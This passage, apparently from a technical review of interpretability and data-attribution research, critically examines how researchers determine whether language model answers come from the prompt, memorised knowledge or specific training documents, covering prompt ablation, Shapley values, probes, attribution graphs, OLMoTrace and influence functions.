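A scale that only reverses and stretches the values is fairly easy to work out, so the researchers tried a harder one on the solubility data. With *u* as the original value rescaled to between 0 and 1, they used

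$$y' = 50\,(\sin(4\pi u) + 1)$$

The new value rises and falls twice as solubility increases, so two molecules with very different solubilities can get the same value. Three large models still reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.75. Busch and colleagues argue that stored knowledge of solubility would be almost useless here, because the new values have a correlation of only −0.19 with the old ones. That holds for a model that simply reports a remembered solubility, but a model with stored solubilities for the 1,000 examples could in principle use them to work out the curve, although rough estimates would make this difficult.

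### Swapping countries

Unlike blinding, which hides a source, swapping makes two sources conflict. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey of people in 125 countries. It asked them whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would. Four models predicted each country's average answer to the second question.

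Given only a country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average. Adding the share of people who were willing to give reduced the error to 5.4 points. Powdthavee and Geiger then put poor countries' names on rich countries' data, and vice versa, to test whether the models were using the data or recalling something about the country. The models' average error changed by less than a point. They conclude that the models reason from the data instead of retrieving stored values.

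Average error is the wrong measure for this, because it can stay the same when the answers change. Suppose the true figure is 50%, and a model answers 45% before the swap and 55% after. Its error is 5 points both times, although its answer has moved by 10. Comparing each answer after the swap with the model's ordinary answers for the two countries would have shown which it was closer to. Experiments with false documents make a similar comparison when they count how often a model gives the document's answer and how often it gives its own.

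Another of their tests goes against their conclusion for the two best models. They replaced the share of willing people with a false figure, 15% in countries where most were willing and 75% in the others. A model that relied on this figure should do worse with a badly wrong one than with none:

| Model | Rise in error without the figure | Rise in error with a false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.5 points | 0.8 points (not significant) |
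| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 points | 1.6 points |

For both models, the false figure hurt predictions less than leaving the figure out. The models may have given it less weight because it didn't fit what they had learned about the country. The false figure had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (5.3 and 3.8 points), but these were the less accurate models.

Powdthavee and Geiger also argue that memorisation would produce equally large errors everywhere, whereas the models did better in richer countries with more internet access. But training text contains more about those countries, so memorisation should also produce smaller errors there.

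Better evidence that the models didn't need to memorise the survey comes from GPT-4o mini. Its reported training cutoff was October 2023, before the survey results were published, but given only the country's name, it was off by 9.0 points, not much more than Claude. Some of that accuracy could come from a prior about people in general. Worldwide, people thought that 43% of others would give, and the study doesn't report how close a model would get by answering 43% for every country.

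### Deleting the clue an answer needs

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) used puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. The puzzles are meant to contain everything a solver needs.

In each of 53 puzzles, the researchers looked for an example with a word that was needed to answer a question and appeared in no other example. They found one in 46 puzzles and deleted it. They also made a version of every puzzle with one randomly chosen example removed. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had to answer "N/A" when a question couldn't be solved.

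The average share of exactly correct answers fell only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.66 for Gemini, the only significant drop, and by about 0.02 for the other two models. Gemini also judged whether each altered puzzle could still be solved. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, it judged an altered version unsolvable but then scored at least as well on it as on the original. Majmudar and Filatova argue that deduction from the remaining examples can't explain this, but they don't claim to know whether the cause is memorisation, knowledge of the language or some other kind of inference.

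One of their own examples casts doubt on even the more cautious claim. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, they deleted the only example containing *hoti* ("is"), which two of the eight questions require. One of these questions asks for a translation of "rājo gāmassa devo hoti", and the puzzle separately gives the words for king, god and village. A solver who has never seen Pali could guess that the remaining word means "is", then use it in the other question. Gemini scored 0.88 with and without the example, which is consistent with seven correct answers out of eight. It therefore probably got at least one of the two questions right, but it could have done so without relying on memory.

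The 21 cases also vary. On the Saisiyat puzzle, Gemini scored zero both times, which is no evidence of a hidden source. It had perfect scores on Welsh and Swedish, languages that its training data presumably covers well. Its score rose in seven cases, most notably from 0.70 to 0.90 for Cherokee, but each model attempted each version only once. Scores also fell by up to 0.40 on versions that Gemini had labelled solvable, so chance could explain many changes in either direction. Most questions in a puzzle didn't depend on the deleted example. Scoring only those that did, over several attempts, would make the results much easier to interpret.

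A cruder test gives clearer evidence of outside knowledge. With all the examples removed, the models still answered 15% to 27% of the questions correctly. Some of these correct answers could again come from clues in the questions.

### Scoring each part of a prompt

Researchers can also delete every part of a prompt in turn and give each a score. The simplest method, called leave-one-out, measures how much the log probability of the answer falls when part *i* is missing:

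$$\text{score}_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt without } i)$$

Deleting one part of the prompt at a time fails when two parts contain the same information. Suppose a prompt includes the sentences "Ingrid Sandström was born in Chile" and "Sandström is a native of Chile", and the model answers "Chile" if it sees at least one of them. Deleting either sentence doesn't change the answer, so both get a score of zero, as an irrelevant sentence would, although the model couldn't answer if both were deleted. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure with three AI agents that all give the same perfect answer. None of them gets credit, because the other two make it unnecessary.

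The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the result. The sentence with "born in" gets all the credit when it is added first and none when it is added second, so each sentence gets half. Averaging also solves the problem in the Lindgren example at the beginning, where the share credited to her name depended on which cue came first. Long prompts have too many orders to try, so researchers estimate the value from a random sample of them, as *TracLLM* (2025) explains.

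But a Shapley value of a half doesn't reveal that the sentences are interchangeable, as *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) shows for two identical models. Two sentences that are useless separately but give the answer together would also get a half each. A measure of interaction can tell the two cases apart. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, averages a quantity of this form over different sets of other inputs:

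$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{first only}) - V(\text{second only}) + V(\text{neither})$$

Here *V* is how well the model does with those inputs. If *V* is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, the results are:

| Measure | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting one sentence | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each sentence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
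| Interaction | −1 | 1 |

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that takes less computation for long prompts. It repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences, records the probability of the original answer each time, and fits a formula in which each remaining sentence adds a fixed amount, its score, to the log odds of that answer. Because few sentences usually matter, a small number of rounds can be enough, such as 32 for a text of 98 sentences. The method consistently matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention.

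Random deletion sometimes removes both sentences about Sandström at once, so it can detect that they matter. It copes less well with many repetitions. Suppose each sentence has a 50% chance of being deleted and *n* sentences give the same answer. One of them makes a difference only when all the others are missing, so the average effect of including it is

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

This is 1/2 for two sentences but only about 0.002 for ten. The Shapley value would be 1/10.

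*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that scores each part of the prompt by the information the rest of the prompt can't supply, so repeated information scores low by design. The method is useful for finding unique evidence, but it wouldn't show that the model got Sandström's birthplace from the prompt.

Real clues often overlap only partly. Yang and colleagues gave models up to three aids with each sentence: labels for the meaning and grammar of the words, an explanation from the grammar book, and an English translation. With all three, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B rose from 43.6% to 74.0%, a gain of 30.3 points. They also tested every combination, so their results are enough to calculate each aid's Shapley value:

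| Aid | Gain when added alone | Loss when removed from the full prompt | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word labels | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Explanation | 12.1 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Translation | 24.9 | 14.5 | 19.7 |

The gains from adding each aid alone total 40.4 points, more than the 30.3-point gain from adding them all together, because the aids overlap. The losses from removing each one total only 20.1 points. The Shapley values add up to 30.3 points because they always sum to the full gain.

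### When the other cue is in the weights

A memorised fact can make a sentence in the prompt look unimportant, as with the article about Lindgren's birthplace, and editing the prompt can't remove that fact from the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* examines this by fine-tuning models on some documents and comparing passages' scores before and after. Ideally, a passage that supports the answer should keep its rank when the model also learns its contents. For each of four scoring methods tested on Llama 3 8B, the agreement between rankings before and after fine-tuning was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Fine-tuning can change a model in other ways too, so the added knowledge may not explain all of this. Still, a low score can mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew its contents.

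Blinding is a way around the problem, because it makes much of the stored knowledge unusable without touching the weights. Together with the runs without examples, it allows a rough comparison of the two sources in the molecular study. These are the correlations for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Property | Stored knowledge, no examples | 1,000 examples, fully blinded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
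| Lipophilicity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Atomisation energy | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

For solubility, either source is nearly enough on its own, so removing one makes it look unimportant. The 0.92 under full blinding therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use its stored knowledge when it could. For lipophilicity, the sources worked much better together than separately. For atomisation energy, stored knowledge added nothing measurable to the examples. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the runs without examples used a different prompt and different molecules. Disguised molecules may also be harder for a model to process, even when the task requires no knowledge of chemistry.

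## Finding the source from activations and training data

Changing a prompt can show that a source is enough to produce an answer, but the model may have used a different one. With an open model, researchers can also read and edit the hidden states while the model writes its answer. For a few models, including Pythia and OLMo, they also have the training data, so they can search it for the documents behind an answer or train another model without them.

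### A probe for the source of an answer

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether it was answering from the prompt or from memory. A probe needs labelled examples to learn from. Earlier studies got them from prompts that contradicted a stored fact, where the answer revealed which source had won. Brink and colleagues object that this mixes up the source of an answer with the way a model settles a conflict. Their method, AttriWiki, leaves the model only one source:

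1. Take a Wikipedia passage and a name that occurs in it, such as Mary Shelley in a passage about *Frankenstein*.
2. Test in three ways whether the model can supply the name without seeing it. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, remove it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. If not, leave it in, so that the model has to read it.
4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and record the hidden states as the model completes it.

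This gave about 25,000 examples each for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. A linear probe on a weighted average of all layers at the first generated token reached a macro F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on articles it wasn't trained on. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals part of the answer, but not most of it.

The linear probe also did well on two other datasets, with an accuracy of 92% to nearly 100%. One, WebQuestions, has questions without passages, so the answers must come from memory. From the other, SQuAD, Brink and colleagues kept questions that the model could answer only with the passage. But a probe that merely noticed whether the prompt contained a passage would have scored 100% on both. They therefore ran three further tests, each aimed at a different shortcut:

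| Test | Shortcut it checks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A known fact with an unrelated passage | "There is a passage, so the answer came from the prompt" | The probe still attributed 92% of answers to memory |
| A known fact with a passage that states it | "The model knows this, so the answer came from memory" | The probe attributed 87% of answers to the prompt |
| An unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | "The answer is in the passage, so it came from the prompt" | Accuracy fell to 72%, and to 54% for a more complex, nonlinear probe |

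The nonlinear probe was little better than chance in the third test, and the linear one also seems to rely partly on whether the answer occurs in the passage. Some of the linear probe's apparent errors may be correct, though, because a model could have copied the answer from the unrelated passage. The 87% in the second test doesn't measure accuracy, because both sources gave the same answer and nobody knows which one the model used.

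When the prompt contradicted a stored fact, the linear probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81. An earlier probe by Tighidet and colleagues, which was trained on such conflicts, scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The linear probe did badly on questions about companies and their products, a subject that AttriWiki hardly covers.

A company could use such a probe to flag chatbot answers that don't come from its own policy documents. Brink and colleagues found that answers from the wrong source, as judged by the probe, were more often incorrect. When the passage was irrelevant and the model needed its memory, answers attributed to the prompt were wrong up to about 70% more often. When the model needed the passage, answers attributed to memory were wrong about 30% more often. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 40% would rise to 68% in the first case and 52% in the second. Many answers from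 the right source were also wrong.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe finds a pattern in the hidden states that correlates with the source of the answer, but the model may not use that pattern. In both the flight experiment and the one on countries and continents, information was readable in layers where changing it had little or no effect. Which layers matter also depends on the model. When Wei and colleagues edited the signal for which of two countries a question asked about, Gemma was sensitive to edits in its middle layers, but Llama was not sensitive across any sustained range of layers.

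Patching can test whether the model uses the signal that the probe reads. Suppose a passage names the wrong author of *Frankenstein* and the model repeats the error. Researchers could replace the part of the hidden state that the probe reads with its value from a run in which the model answered from memory. If the model then wrote "Mary Shelley", and random changes of the same size had no such effect, the model would appear to use this signal to select its source. The passage and the model's memory have to disagree, because otherwise switching between them wouldn't change the answer. Brink and colleagues didn't run this test on their probe. The single direction that Minder and colleagues found in Llama, which switches the model between document and memory, passed a similar test.

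When the sources agree, researchers can use ablation instead, for example by stopping the model from attending to the passage. If the answer disappears, the model needed the passage, unless the change disrupted the model in some other way. If the answer survives, the model may still have been using the passage and switched to memory only once the passage was blocked.

### Tracing one answer through the model

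Patching tests one part of a model at a time, whereas an *attribution graph* attempts to map the whole route from a prompt to a particular answer. *WASD* (2026) explains that researchers build one by replacing parts of the model with approximations that are easier to interpret. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the resulting graph. Its nodes are the prompt tokens, the candidates for the next token, and *features*, which are patterns that the replacement for the MLP layers detects. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another.

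The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" doesn't mention Texas, so a model that answers it in two steps has to retrieve the state and then its capital, Austin. The graph should then contain a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs for questions like this in Llama 3.1 8B and uses another language model to summarise what each group of features does.

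Such summaries can be wrong, so they need testing. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) swaps labelled groups of features in a small version of Gemma 2 and compares the results with those for random groups. Some swaps don't have the expected effect. The paper suggests this is partly because the graph treats the model's attention pattern as fixed, while the model recomputes attention after a swap. The paper covers only two-step factual questions and doesn't claim to fully identify the variables the model computes with.

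Keeping the attention pattern fixed seriously limits how well a graph can determine whether an answer came from the prompt. The graph can show that information from "Dallas" reached the answer, but not why the model attended to Dallas rather than another city in the prompt.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for stored facts more directly. It edits a fact in the model, rebuilds the graph and checks which features changed. In the 24 edits it tested by patching, these features seemed to represent knowledge surrounding the answer and not just the answer's name. However, an edit could create a new route to an answer, so the changed features may not be the ones that carried the original fact.

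Even a complete graph would not reveal which documents taught the model that Dallas is in Texas. For that, researchers need the training data.

### Searching the training text

The simplest approach is a text search. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that compares an answer from OLMo 2 32B with the model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents:

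1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens keeps 23 matches.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match. It then ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the question and answer.

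This takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. The index sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the system can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the system found the same wording in OLMo's training data. A user can open the source and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as the cause of an answer. The model might have written the same sentence without that page, having learned the fact from another page that worded it differently.

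Exact search also misses sources that differ slightly from the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke a match into shorter pieces that also occurred in many other documents, so for longer snippets the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace can also make a match look longer than it is. Barmina and colleagues point out that it merges overlapping matches into one highlighted stretch, which may not occur in full anywhere in the training data.

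### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how an answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model with the new weighting would give the exact effect, but it would be far too expensive to do for every document. The estimate works as follows:

1. Ideally, training ends at a point where no small change to the weights lowers the average loss. If document *z* now gets a little extra importance, ε, it pulls the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss.
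2. The rest of the training data resists, because the same movement makes the model worse at predicting it. The more steeply the average loss rises in a direction, the less the weights move that way. A matrix called the Hessian, *H*, describes this curvature, and its inverse converts the pull into a movement.
3. The movement then changes the probability of the answer, depending on how sensitive the answer is to each weight.

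Put together, this gives

$$\frac{d \log p(\text{answer})}{d\varepsilon} = g_{\text{answer}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

where the gradients *g* list how quickly the loss on the answer and on the document changes with each weight. A positive result means that the document supports the answer.

Suppose a model has a single weight (all figures here are invented). Raising the weight lowers the document's loss at a rate of 3 and the answer's loss at a rate of 2, and the curvature is 6. The influence is then (−2)(−3)/6, or 1. In a training set of 1,000 documents, adding a second copy of this one corresponds to an ε of 0.001, so it would raise the log probability of the answer by about 0.001.

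For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared three ways to do so:

- **GradSim** ignores the curvature and only checks whether the two gradients point in similar directions.
- **TrackStar**, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compresses the gradients with random projections and estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients.
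- **K-FAC** describes the curvature of each layer as a product of two much smaller matrices. Many studies use a refined version called EK-FAC.

Some studies simplify further by using only the MLP weights or a sample of the documents. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model earlier. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that in that case the score describes how the trained model responds when a document is given more weight, which isn't quite the same as the effect of retraining without it.

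### Checking the estimates by retraining

Dai and colleagues tested the estimates with models small enough to retrain. The models had about 67 million parameters and were trained on English Wikipedia. The tests used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

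For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers set aside the sentences that contained the pattern. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the training data, and trained a new model. Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further, with a median of about 12, than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on other patterns by only 0.3, so the sentences weren't just useful in general.

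This is good evidence that the scores can find a group of sentences that matters. It doesn't show that any single sentence's score is accurate, because the researchers always removed 60,000 at once. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that other recent studies found only a weak match between influence estimates and the effects of deleting or reweighting examples in large language models.

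Sindlinger and colleagues instead checked what the top-ranked sentences contained. They trained pairs of models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact. When only the full model learned the pattern or fact, a good influence method should rank the removed sentences highly. For patterns like the one in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern, but no more than 30% did for words like "himself". K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts.

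In the models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France" named both the subject and the answer, while 66% named just one. Ranking those sentences highly isn't necessarily an error, because a sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city. It may therefore strengthen a population prior rather than the memorised fact.

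Some of the rankings look like a side effect of the method. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", made up 22% of the top-ranked sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate, which they believe gives too much weight to names in very short texts.

### Matching passages and influential ones

A passage can state a fact clearly and still have little influence on the model's answer. Chang and colleagues tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the prompt "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", one retrieved passage does state the fact, describing him as a French painter born in Paris. But overall, BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated a fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that made the model more likely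 to give the answer. Many of these influential passages reinforced priors about names or types of question. The two kinds of passage became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer changed, because they couldn't retrain such a large model for every passage. This shows the passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training. If the model already assigns the answer a high probability, a passage that states the fact can't raise it much, even if the model first learned the fact from that passage.

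Retraining avoids this problem, as in the grammar experiment. For the sentence about adults and Victoria, BM25 favours sentences containing words like "adults", "Victoria" and "noticed". Dai and colleagues retrained models without the 60,000 most influential sentences for a pattern, and accuracy fell more than when they removed the 60,000 with the best word matches. The influential sentences had about half the word overlap of the BM25 group, but were much more likely than random sentences to share part of the pattern's grammatical structure.

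When training data repeats a fact many times, a matching page can also have little influence on the model. If a thousand pages state that Paris is the capital of France, a text search can find all of them, but removing any one would hardly change the model. Equivalent sentences in a prompt likewise have little individual influence. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) identifies redundancy as one reason why attribution methods perform poorly. It also reports that BM25 does better than influence methods on some tests and worse on others, so text search and influence methods are not safe substitutes for each other.

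### Documents behind facts and documents behind reasoning

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions to compare factual recall with simple mathematics. They gave two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 questions of each type. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and the mathematical ones involved arithmetic, slopes or linear equations. For every answer, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on it.

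Answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. But a document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often demonstrated a method, for instance in a formula or code, and code was far more common among them than in the overall training data.

The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers themselves. They found the answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. They almost never found the answers to the mathematical questions, even when those answers occurred elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

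This suggests that the models solved the problems with a general method rather than by retrieving stored solutions. The missing answers are stronger evidence than the shared documents, because slope questions have similar wording, which could also make their influential documents more similar. However, the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so a document with a worked solution could have been in the rest of the training data. To check their method for finding influential documents, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again without the most influential ones. Accuracy fell more than when they removed random documents, but this tested fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data used in the main experiment.

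The results also affect how to interpret a match in OLMoTrace. When OLMo solved a competition problem, the system found one line of its solution in the post-training data:

$$\frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

The model may have memorised this line. But if it had learned the general method from many other documents, it could have written the same line without ever seeing it.

### Withholding and inserting documents

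The strongest test is to train a model on deliberately changed data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with pairs of models trained on Wikipedia, with surprising results. They tested 3,221 facts whose subject and answer occurred together in at least ten places. For each fact, a model had to pick the right answer from a list of about 30 on average, and do so with three different wordings.

The full model got 20.5% of these facts right, or about 660. For the second model, the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of those facts. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common. The second model still got 17.3% right. Of the facts the full model got right, the second model missed 261 and got about 400 right.

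The model may have kept its correct answers after filtering because the filter missed sentences that used an unusual name or a pronoun, or because the model guessed some answers from priors. Whatever the reason, finding an answer in the training data of a model that answers correctly isn't enough to show that the sentences containing it were necessary.

It's also unclear whether the removed data caused all 261 losses. The second model must have gained about 160 facts that the full model lacked. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in its training data, the model may be less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models were also trained on their data in different orders, so some facts may have been lost and others gained by chance. Training a second full model with another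 order would show how many.

When researchers remove training text, a control helps separate the effect of losing particular facts from the effect of having less text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tests whether a model can answer in Persian using facts it learned in English. The researchers remove Persian sentences that contain both the subject and the answer of a fact or, in a stricter version, every Persian sentence that mentions the subject. In the control, they remove random Persian sentences but keep any that mention a subject or answer from the test.

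Inserting invented facts into training data makes it easier to be sure that the model didn't learn them elsewhere. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) creates 2,000 false pairings of countries and capitals and mixes some of them into ordinary training text for Pythia-410M. One version of the text gives the facts only as statements. Another, with the same total number of tokens, also gives them as questions and answers. As the title indicates, a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it.

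Researchers can also use controlled training to study heuristics. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models learn to compare two entities in three phases. Changing the mix of training data changes which phases appear and when, so the heuristics a model acquires depend on the statistics of its data. OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters go through the same phases on natural text, although the researchers only observed these models and did not change their training data.

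### From exposure to behaviour

Retraining a large model for each question is too expensive, but researchers can check what a finished model's training data contains. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 2 in *LUMOS*. They searched its pretraining data for the names of people, places and other subjects, and wrote multiple-choice questions from the text. They compared common subjects with those that occurred exactly once, and also trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct.

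| Model | Correct answers, common subjects | Correct answers, subjects seen once | Probe score, subjects seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 86.5% | 53.6% | 84.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 87.7% | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 92.2% | 68.2% | 84.3% |

The last two columns measure different things, so comparing them doesn't support Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models store many rare facts that they fail to express. A probe can detect that an answer is wrong, for instance because the subject is unfamiliar to the model, even if the hidden states don't contain the right answer. Calderon and colleagues' experiments with facts from Wikipedia are better evidence that models can store facts without being able to recall them.

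Ye and colleagues tested the models on facts they couldn't have seen by asking about events after March 2025. The 32B model answered about 44% of these questions correctly, compared with 80% to 83% of questions about material from its training data. Guessing would give 25%, so priors and clues in the options may have helped. The gap between the two kinds of question is partly due to selection, because the researchers guarded against leaks by keeping only questions that all three models had failed in every attempt without answer options. A gap remained when they included the excluded questions, but its size varied.

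They also asked the models to judge their own answers. The 32B model's judgements were right about 84% of the time on academic material it had seen, but approving every answer would have been almost as accurate, because the model had answered 83% of those questions correctly. On unseen events, its judgements were right only 53% to 55% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have been right about 56% of the time. Ye and colleagues describe the drop as a collapse of self-assessment outside the training data, but acknowledge that they didn't account for the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers. The figures are weak evidence that the model could judge its answers even on familiar material.

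Exposure made much less difference in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the 32B model solved 90.1% of a set of school problems from its training data and 87.6% of unseen problems from the same source. This fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that models learn reusable methods, though similar problems elsewhere in the training data could also have helped.

LUMOS traces a fact from the training data through the hidden states to the answer, but Ye and colleagues didn't insert or remove any documents. Common subjects differ from rare ones in more than how often they appear in the training data. For example, answers to questions about common subjects may be easier to guess. Searching for exact names also misses paraphrases. Wang and colleagues' task-grams, which count related phrases in the training data, have the same limits.

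### Methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Question it answers | Main way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Prompts and answers | Which information is enough for the answer? | Sources overlap, or the change makes the task harder |
| Probe | Hidden states | Do the hidden states contain a sign of the source? | The probe learns a shortcut, or the model doesn't use the sign |
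| Patching or ablation | Hidden states that researchers can edit | Does changing this part of the model change the answer? | A backup route hides the effect, or the edit causes general damage |
| Attribution graph | Weights and a replacement model | Which route leads from the prompt to this answer? | The replacement works differently, or the graph leaves out how attention formed |
| Exact text search | Full training data | Does this wording occur in the training data? | The matching document had no effect on the answer |
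| Influence function | Weights and training data | Which documents would make the answer more likely if they counted for more? | The approximations fail, or many documents contain the same information |
| Comparing seen and unseen facts | Training data and answers | Is the model more accurate on facts it has seen? | The seen facts are easier, or the search misses paraphrases |
| Controlled training | Training data and the means to train new models | Does adding or removing these documents change what the model does? | The filter misses some documents, or the models differ by chance |
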